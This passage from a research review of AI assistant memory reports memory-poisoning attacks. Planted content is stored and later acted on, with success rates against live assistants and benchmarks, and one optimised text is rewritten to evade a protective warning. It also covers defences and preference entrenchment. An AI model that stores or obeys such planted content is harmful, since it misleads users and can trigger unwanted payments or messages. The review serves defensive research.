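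Pulipaka and colleagues also tried the attack by hand on live products. It succeeded in 24 of 25 cases on both ChatGPT and Claude, and in 22 of 25 on Kimi. They had picked attacks that already worked in the laboratory, so the results show that these products were vulnerable but are weak evidence of how often an attack would succeed.

### Which memory designs are more exposed

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares two open-source assistants, OpenClaw and Hermes, running on the same language model. Its benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 test cases. OpenClaw stored the unwanted content in 34% of cases and Hermes in 67%. OpenClaw later acted on 17% of the entries it had stored, and Hermes on 65%. Multiplying these averages gives a rough overall success rate of 6% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

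Hermes saves information more readily than OpenClaw and puts its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model decides to. The gap between them was widest for false statements written as ordinary facts, which OpenClaw stored 8% of the time and Hermes 65%. The features that make Hermes more exposed are also meant to make it better at long tasks.

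The MemoryDojo benchmark, from Yang and colleagues, keeps the model fixed and varies the memory system. The researchers planted one text in the first of a series of tasks and observed how it affected the rest. An optimiser then rewrote the text to suit each system. The figures are for GPT-5.6 Luna on tasks of the same kind, such as banking.

| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected, optimised text |
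|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 44% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 30% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 21% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 9% |

Mem0 stored the planted text less often, perhaps because it extracts separate facts and drops some of the rest. Graphiti stored the text almost every time, but its search returns relations between people and things, and these often omitted it. An operator who inspected only the store would have judged Graphiti as vulnerable as A-MEM.

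A fuller memory weakened the attack. When the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations and the tasks were of different kinds, the planted text affected at most 5% of later tasks, and none with Letta. With Memora, it still affected at least one later task in 45% of the series. A new user's nearly empty memory is probably easier to influence than one with years of history.

### Filters and source rankings

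Filters that look for suspicious wording miss many of these attacks. In MPBench, the best of four filters caught 68% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. It caught 84% of attacks with recognisable signs, such as an explicit instruction, but only 43% of those written to look like ordinary content. Another filter flagged more than half of the harmless texts.

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested the extreme case of false statements that contain no instructions. They made up 1.2% of a memory store and reduced the accuracy of answers based on it from 85% to 30%. The filter was good at catching hidden instructions, but it let through all 360 of these statements because it could not detect falsehoods.

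Software can instead favor memories from trusted sources. Karunanidhi's system, a product of his own company, scored each memory by its similarity to the question and added a bonus if the source was trusted. At the default setting, an untrusted memory could outrank a trusted one if its similarity score was 0.175 higher. The false statements gained 0.32 by imitating the wording of likely questions, so the bonus made no measurable difference. A stronger setting increased the required lead to about 0.54. In a store where most outside content was harmless, this brought accuracy back up from 32% to 70%. But where the correct answers came from outside, the system never retrieved them and accuracy was 4%.

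### Labels, confirmation and expiry

*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested several defences together, with and without an attacker. Six models each acted as an office assistant in a simulation lasting 60 sessions, paying suppliers and sending reports. The software labelled every memory as coming from the user or from an outside document. In one condition, the model only saw the labels. In the other, the software enforced them by preventing an outside memory from triggering a payment or a message until the user had confirmed it, and by making it expire after 20 sessions.

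| Model | Planted items that succeeded: no defence | Labels only | Enforced | Requests completed without asking, no attacker: no defence | Labels only | Enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 90% | 86% |
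| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 75% | 86% |

Labels alone were nearly enough for four models but clearly failed for Llama. Enforcement is safer because an upgrade can change how a model treats labels. Enforcement added only one exchange with the user for each legitimate fact from outside, such as a supplier's new account number.

Labels without enforcement were more of a nuisance for the models that respected them, because of how the software merged memories. When it combined a user's answer with an outside note on the same subject, the result counted as untrusted, so the model asked the user again. An operator can avoid this by never merging entries from trusted sources with entries from untrusted ones.

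Expiry limits how long a planted entry stays in memory, but it also deletes useful facts. Under enforcement, between 1% and 7% of requests needed a detail that was missing from memory, though some models had never saved it. Labels also made it possible to remove planted items. After Motwani withdrew the malicious documents, none remained in the labelled stores, while 67% to 93% of the saved items remained in the unlabelled ones. She did not measure how many legitimate memories were also deleted.

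Confirmation works only if the user reviews requests carefully. The 5% for Llama is based on a user who approves one bad request in ten, and it rises to 15% if the user approves half. A casual "yes" in the chat is even weaker protection. In MPBench, OpenClaw stored 68% of the planted instructions that took effect after an ordinary affirmative reply, compared with 18% of direct instructions to store something. A confirmation should therefore appear outside the conversation and show the exact entry and its source. Asking before every save would be more thorough than asking before consequential actions, but ChatGPT saves most memories unprompted, so this could mean many requests, and people who see too many stop reading them.

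Motwani's planted texts were simple and did not adapt to the defences, but real attackers would adapt theirs. Pulipaka and colleagues found that an optimised warning in the system prompt cut the rate at which Kimi K2.6 stored planted preferences from 95% to 6%, but rewriting the planted text to get round the warning raised it to 65%. Enforced rules don't depend on wording in this way, though wording might still influence the user's decision to confirm.

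Some defences do little harm to everyday chat. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four on harmless conversations and found no detectable loss of accuracy and at most 4.5% more tokens. But the source check had nothing to flag because all the content counted as the user's own, so the test doesn't show how it would affect assistants that read email. A filter on retrieved memories withheld at least one memory from 15% of questions, and in an audit of 50 withheld memories, only two had been withheld for good reason.

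## How do early or wrong preferences become entrenched?

A preference memory can also go wrong without an attacker. Suppose an assistant guesses from one short message that a user likes bullet points. It answers in bullet points, the user doesn't complain, and the software counts that as evidence for the guess. The next answer is then more likely to have bullet points, even if the user never had a preference.

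CIPHER, the method described earlier that learns from users' edits, has a step like this. When a user barely edits a draft, CIPHER again stores the preference it used to write that draft, attached to the new document. The memory systems in the MemoryDojo tests avoid the most direct form of the loop because the record they learn from leaves out the retrieved memories, but it still includes the answers those memories influenced.

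### A toy model of the loop

In an illustrative model, an assistant can answer in style A or style B, and the user likes both equally. The store starts with one vote for each style. For each request, the assistant picks a style with probability equal to its share of the votes, the user accepts the answer, and the store adds a vote for that style.

The first pick is a fair coin toss. If it comes out as A, then A has two votes out of three and wins the next pick with probability 2/3, then 3/4, and so on. The chance that the first $n$ picks are all A is

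$$\frac12\cdot\frac23\cdot\frac34\cdots\frac{n}{n+1}=\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

A run therefore starts with ten identical picks, of either style, 18% of the time, compared with 0.2% for fair coin tosses. This model is called Pólya's urn, and its long-run share of A is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In half of all runs, one style ends up with more than 75% of the picks, although the user had no preference. The style that happens to be picked first ends up with the majority in three quarters of runs.

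Each new vote also matters less than the one before. The first moves A's share from 50% to 67% or 33%, and the thousandth moves it by at most 0.1 percentage points. An engineer who checked the store after a year would see a preference that looked stable and well supported.

Occasional random picks and expiring votes both change the outcome, though expiry does not help by itself.

| Change to the model | What happens to A's share |
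|---|---|
| One pick in ten is a coin toss, and every acceptance counts | It tends to 50%, but each halving of the typical gap takes about a thousand times as many requests |
| One pick in ten is a coin toss, and only those acceptances count | After 1,000 requests, it is within about 10 points of 50% in 95% of runs |
| Only the last ten votes count | It reaches 0% or 100%, typically within a few dozen requests, and stays there |
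| Only the last ten votes count, and one pick in ten is a coin toss | It is often far from 50%, but not always on the same side |

Random picks work best when the software ignores acceptances of its other picks, which mostly reflect what it chose to show. Expiring old reactions alone makes things worse for an indifferent user, because chance eventually fills the short list of stored reactions with one style and the other never comes back. Expiry helps when a user's tastes change and the user objects to the old style, because ten new reactions can then replace the old ones.

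Real users have preferences and reject some answers. Suppose a user always accepts A but rejects B one time in five, and a rejected answer adds no vote. A wins eventually, but each doubling of the ratio of A votes to B votes takes about 32 times as many votes, so after an early run of B, the user could lose interest in the product before A catches up. A's eventual win is also too extreme, because its share tends to 100% even though the user was content with B four times out of five.

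### From a guess to a narrower answer

The loop starts with a guess about the user, and models often make such guesses. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented users and asked for six kinds of personalised text, such as a gift idea or a description of the user's home. A judge model checked 143,616 claims about the users against the three facts. For every model, between 35% and 49% of the claims were based on a stereotype or had no basis. The average was 27% for gift ideas and 58% for home descriptions.

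These figures come from a task that almost forces a model to invent, because nobody can describe a stranger's home from three facts. They are therefore not error rates for stored memories. When the researchers asked the same models to list inferences and link them to evidence, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of them incorrect. In the audit of real ChatGPT memories described earlier, about 9% of entries had weak support or none, although the software had created almost all of them unprompted. The larger risk is that a system writes an invented detail into an answer and later saves it as a fact.

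Sun and colleagues also ran a small pilot in which each model maintained profiles of two invented users over eight rounds. GPT-5.5's profiles grew from about 19 inferred attributes to 125. Some models dropped many attributes, but none dropped one because a later message contradicted it. GPT-5.5 kept "urban professional lifestyle" for a user who later described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The prompt had told the models to retain earlier attributes, so the growth is weak evidence about real products, but the failure to correct a plain contradiction is more worrying.

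A stored guess then affects what the user sees. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) gives the example of a user who once mentioned enjoying lively gatherings at home and now asks about a moody cat. The memory made words such as "reunion" much more likely to appear in the answer, when they would otherwise have had almost no chance.

Personalization can also hide useful options. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, pooled models' suggestions for 100 open-ended questions and marked which would be useful to each of 50 invented users. Averaged over 13 models, answers written without personal information covered 81% of the useful options. Coverage fell to 43% with a profile, 55% with retrieved memories and 40% with both. Asking five of the models to first consider whether they needed the personal information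 raised coverage by at most 14 percentage points. Users can't accept an option they never see, so in the toy model that option would never gain a vote.

### When users correct the system, and when they stop

A user can break the loop by objecting, if the correction lasts. *PAIR* (2026) reports on real people using a companion that infers their emotions. Six participants said it had taken their feedback into account, while nine said their corrections did not last or that they had eventually stopped correcting it. One found that occasional activities mentioned at sign-up had become standing assumptions.

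Over a 14-day deployment of PAIR, *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) found that people's opening messages became about 3.4% shorter each day, or roughly a third shorter by the end. Their ratings of PAIR's helpfulness rose slightly. They may have written less because the companion already had the background. Either way, PAIR received less new text that could reveal a mistake.

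In interviews, some users have described AI systems that held on to early impressions or requirements. Guo, He and Quan (2026), in *Before Bringing It Up*, interviewed eight people about AI companions' memory. One complained that even after opening up to a companion, "he still thinks I am very guarded". Another said a companion treated them as an introvert in every situation, though explicit corrections sometimes helped. In Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, one of 18 interviewees described an assistant that kept revising code to fit the first requirement, until the interviewee gave up and started again in a new environment. This may have happened within a single conversation, since several participants confused a chat's context with stored memory. These accounts show that the problem occurs, but the samples are too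 small to show how often.

### When circumstances change

A stored preference can become outdated, and people rarely announce the change in a form that software can match to the old entry. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work and mentions months later that they have broken a leg. A commuting plan should no longer involve a bicycle, even though the user hasn't said that they stopped cycling.

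STALE has 400 such cases, hidden in long simulated histories. For each one, the researchers asked whether the old fact still held, made a request that wrongly assumed it did, and made an ordinary request whose answer depended on the change. The table shows the share of correct responses. The full histories were too long for GPT-4o-mini's context, so when tested without a memory system, it received shortened histories that kept the relevant conversations.

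| System | Direct question | False assumption | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, full history | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5.4, full history | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, shortened history | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

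Gemini usually identified a fact as outdated when asked about it, but complied with most requests that assumed it was still true. This matters for the loop because users also phrase requests in terms of their old habits. When new information arrived, LightMem, an existing memory system, found the matching old entry in 60.5% of cases but marked only 3.3% of those entries for an update.

CUPMEM, the researchers' own prototype, checks old entries whenever new information arrives and marks them as active, outdated or unknown. It also looks for indirect consequences, such as how an injury might affect a commute. CUPMEM made a weak model much better at rejecting false assumptions, though the model still handled most ordinary requests wrongly. *HabitusMem* (2026) takes a related approach, storing beliefs about the user's current preferences and how strongly the history supports them, instead of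 a record of what the user said.

Preference training does not automatically fix the problem. In *Overcoming State Inertia*, Liao (2025) trained a small model with DPO on pairs in which the chosen answer fitted the user's current situation and the rejected one came from an earlier point in the conversation. A judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's only 44.6% of the time. A method that also reduced the model's attention to older turns reached 59%, but it may cause the model to discount an old preference that the user is only refining.

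### Preferences fixed on purpose

Some people want a preference to resist later changes. Someone who has stopped drinking might tell an assistant never to suggest a bar, and want the rule to hold even when they later ask for one. An employer might fix a house style that no employee can switch off. Liao's method makes a similar distinction by letting attention to the user's earlier messages fade with distance, but not attention to the system prompt. If that attention also faded, an attacker could present an instruction to ignore the safety rules as the latest update.

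The same protection keeps a bad rule in force. In the toy model, fixing a preference is like starting the store with 99 votes for A and one for B. The user would then have to choose B 98 times in a row to tie the count. A fixed rule is safer if the user can see that it exists, it has a review date, and a known person can lift it. The user who stopped drinking can presumably lift the rule on a calmer day, but the employee may not know whom to ask.

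### Profiles that move between providers

Switching to another assistant used to give users a fresh start, but now they can bring their profile with them. Google's *Make the switch* (March 2026) presents importing as a way to avoid starting over. According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, users paste a prompt from Gemini into the old assistant and copy the reply back into Gemini. They can also upload their entire chat history.

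Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* includes a prompt for exporting every stored memory from the user's old assistant, in the user's own words where possible and with dates if available. Claude then turns the reply into separate entries that the user can review. Anthropic calls the feature experimental and warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work.

The prompt asks for the user's instructions and corrections, but it doesn't ask the old software to mark which other entries the user stated and which it inferred. A guess can therefore look like the user's own statement to the new assistant, because the user pasted in the text. Gaertner (2026) notes in *A Durable Synthesis of You* that the sample profile in Google's demonstration was described in its own text as "a durable synthesis" of a person's memories, though nobody had written it. The import is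 also likely to be incomplete, since assistants often leave things out when asked what they remember.

Importing still makes it easier to leave a provider, and reading the exported list is a good opportunity to delete mistakes. People differ in what they would want to do with such a list. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) showed users the inferences that a model drew from their ChatGPT histories, and their preferences ranged from preventing an inference to correcting it or restricting its use.

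Google also uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training models, so answers from one company's model can enter another company's training data.

### One group's values in successive models

An entrenched memory affects one user, who can try to delete it, whereas RLHF puts the preferences of one group of raters into a model that everyone uses, and no user can remove them. If developers start each round of training from the previous model, the effect of those preferences also compounds. In the report's first example, raters preferred the brief answer nine times in ten, and training with $\beta=1$ raised its probability from 50% to 90%. A second round with the same reward and the new model as reference would raise it to 98.8%, and a third to 99.9%, even though the raters' opinion had not changed. Developers who start from a fresh model avoid this direct compounding, but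 their training text may include the old model's answers.

People's own views may also shift towards what a model tells them, and the next model then learns from those people. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model this with one language model and $N-1$ people who are all trying to estimate the same quantity. The model gives each person's stated belief a weight of $\lambda_1$, and each person gives the model's a weight of $\lambda_2$, where a weight of 1 means treating it as equal to one's own evidence. The people don't realise that the model's view already contains theirs, so they count the same evidence twice. The group fails to settle on the truth if

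$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2>1.$$

The left-hand side is the factor by which the weight of old evidence grows each time it passes from the people to the model and back. With 100 people and weights of 0.2, the factor is 4, so old evidence soon outweighs anything new that people observe, and the group becomes confident in a wrong answer.

Qiu and colleagues argue that personalisation would merely replace one large echo chamber with many small ones, but their formula suggests that a small one is harder to create. With a single user, $\lambda_1\lambda_2$ alone has to exceed 1, so at least one side must trust the other's view more than its own evidence. The formula also assumes that there is a true answer, so the toy model of votes fits matters of taste better.

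The paper tests the idea with a simulation and with data from real users. In the simulation, GPT-4.1 nano played both 100 people and an authority that summarised their opinions. The group moved to an extreme position on all four topics. The second test used about 838,000 ChatGPT conversations from 167,000 users. After each of the three model updates studied, the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages began to fall faster or rise more slowly. But over the whole year, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. An analysis of the most active users pointed to a loss of variety on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and don't know what caused the drops. Less varied messages also don't show that people can no longer change their beliefs.

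Other studies observe people but cover only part of the loop. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) measures how people and models shift each other's positions in real conversations, and warns that personalisation could make a model easier for its user to sway. *Tailored to you* (2026), a longitudinal experiment, found that giving a chatbot memory did not significantly change how appropriate or competent people thought it was, or whether they regretted what they had shared. None of these studies follows a person's stored preference from the first guess through repeated acceptance, so the full confirmation loop is plausible, but nobody has measured it in real users.

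### The case for remembering

Users also complain when an assistant forgets. One of PAIR's participants had to "list it all over again" after a conversation earlier the same day. In *MultiSessionCollab* (2026), 19 people solved three problems in a row with an assistant that had memory and three with one that didn't. With memory, conversations took fewer turns as the sessions went on, and satisfaction rose. Stored preferences worked less well across different kinds of task, and less well than preferences the user restated.

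Software that keeps testing a stored preference will keep giving some answers in the wrong style. In the toy model, if a user really does prefer A and one answer in ten uses a random style, one answer in twenty comes out wrong for as long as the testing continues. That error rate does little harm when the preference is about bullet points, but it could do serious harm when it is about a food allergy, so the software should never experiment with allergies.

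Asking the user is safer, but it interrupts them, and the question may bring up something painful. Guo and colleagues wrote a prompt called Reconsider that has a model check whether each memory is still true, permitted and useful before relying on it. Two judge models preferred the answers produced with Reconsider by margins of 15 and 23 percentage points. The benefit was unclear for GPT and Claude, however, and no users rated the answers. Reconsider could also make a model too cautious. When a user said "that thing" was disturbing their sleep, Grok asked what they meant, although its notes contained two likely causes, a delayed project and a lease renewal. Both judges preferred the answer that named the causes.

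One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees suggested that the software question users only when new information conflicts with a stored entry. It would display a warning icon with the proposed change and ask the user to accept it. This would spare users most of the questions, but the software would have to detect the conflict, and LightMem missed nearly all the conflicts in STALE even when it had found the old entry.
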